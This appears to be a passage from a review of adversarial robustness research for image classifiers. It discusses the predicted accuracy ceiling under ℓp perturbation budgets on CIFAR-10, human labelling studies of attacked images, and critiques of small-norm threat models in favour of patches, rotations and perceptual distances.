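Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because the forecast extrapolates the fit over more than nine orders of magnitude in computation and assumes one family of networks and one training method.

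To explore what the ceiling might mean, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

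The group classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers made the same mistake, such as labelling a horse as another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

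This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 pictures show. A classifier that agrees with people about those pictures has to lose points on the benchmark. A network could exceed the ceiling only by keeping the original label where people no longer would, a failure that Tramèr and colleagues exposed on MNIST.

The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence. The labellers were three of the researchers, and they misread some of the unaltered images too, which accounts for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points that people lose. The attack was also designed to fool the network. One optimised directly against human vision would presumably lower the human score, so the 90% figure doesn't measure human robustness. People could still read almost two thirds of the images that fooled the network, so invalid images don't explain most of its failures.

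Later evidence on the ceiling is indirect. MeanSparse, the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel lists, scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, although an attack adapted to it lowers that figure. Wu and colleagues report 75.0%. Both scores fit the forecast of slow growth but are too far from 90% to test the limit. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found more images that mislead people within 8/255, by attacking a defence that combines predictions from many layers and resolutions. A lecture audience given a short list of classes mostly called an attacked house a road and an attacked sea a mountain, as the network did. That is only two images, though Fort says such cases were not rare. The same note reports that an earlier attack on this defence exceeded its budget because it restarted each round from the already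 perturbed image, so its changes grew to as much as 160/255. Salvatore and colleagues, however, still describe networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

### Do real attackers need small perturbations?

Even if a norm matched human vision perfectly, attackers might not care whether people notice their changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop or re-film the picture, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

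An attacker who may choose the input can also submit unaltered images until the network misclassifies one. Robust training makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best undefended CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison gets about 0.5% of these images wrong, and Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network gets 6.3% wrong. An attacker would therefore need about 200 attempts on average to find an error in the undefended network and 16 in the robust one.

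Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a small-norm defence gives little protection outside its norm. They tested the strongest ℓ∞ defence for MNIST at the time by changing only background pixels, with no limit on the size of each change. Every digit remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

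Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed in the paper with part of its argument. He thought the number of inputs that a network gets wrong matters less than how easily and repeatably an attacker can find them. Fast gradient sign examples make up a vanishingly small part of image space, but anyone with the gradient can produce one on demand. He and his colleagues had originally proposed small-norm attacks as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder problems. The paper concludes that the best solutions mostly optimise the benchmark directly and have not carried over.

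Defenders of ℓp budgets usually accept most of this criticism. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, agrees that the ℓp threat model is very limited and that robustness under it does not imply safety against realistic attacks. But it argues that a network that fails under this model will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who usually has more freedom. The precise definition also lets researchers check one another's claims. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls ℓp robustness a necessary but not sufficient condition, and notes that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved. It argues that work on language models lacks the same clarity, because researchers have no comparable limit on the attacker and no simple definition of a successful attack.

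The reply is persuasive as long as the budget is too small to change the correct label. With a larger budget, robustness in the norm is no longer necessary, and the MNIST experiments show that it can be a fault. The reply also doesn't justify treating a two-point gain on the benchmark as a gain in security.

### Patches, rotations and perceptual distances

Many attacks don't fit in any small ℓp ball. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* describes one that makes a network label a daisy as a jaguar by changing 2% of the pixels, near the border of the picture. If each value in those pixels changes by 0.5 in a 224-by-224 photograph, the ℓ2 norm is about 27, nine times the usual budget. The attacks in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) changed colours or textures. When 598 online workers compared attacked images with the originals, they picked the attacked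 image as the realistic one 47.6% of the time for colour and 43.3% for texture, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) adds artificial snow, and a few well-placed light flakes caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) urges replacing the norm with a distance that follows human judgement. Candidates include structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and distances between the internal values of a trained network. However, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* compared several of these with human judgements of small changes, and advises against both types as well as pixel norms.

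ℓp robustness seems to help little against such threats. Kang and colleagues note that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs overlaid with geometric patterns that had fooled some networks particularly often, and they stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty.

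*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports the most recent test, which used 1,008 images on which a pair of ℓ∞-robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. An optimiser built the images with an image generator, so there was no original photograph to stay close to. Sixty people chose which of the pair's two labels fitted. The four networks used to make the images agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time, an average that follows from the design because each choice matched exactly one network of the pair. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.
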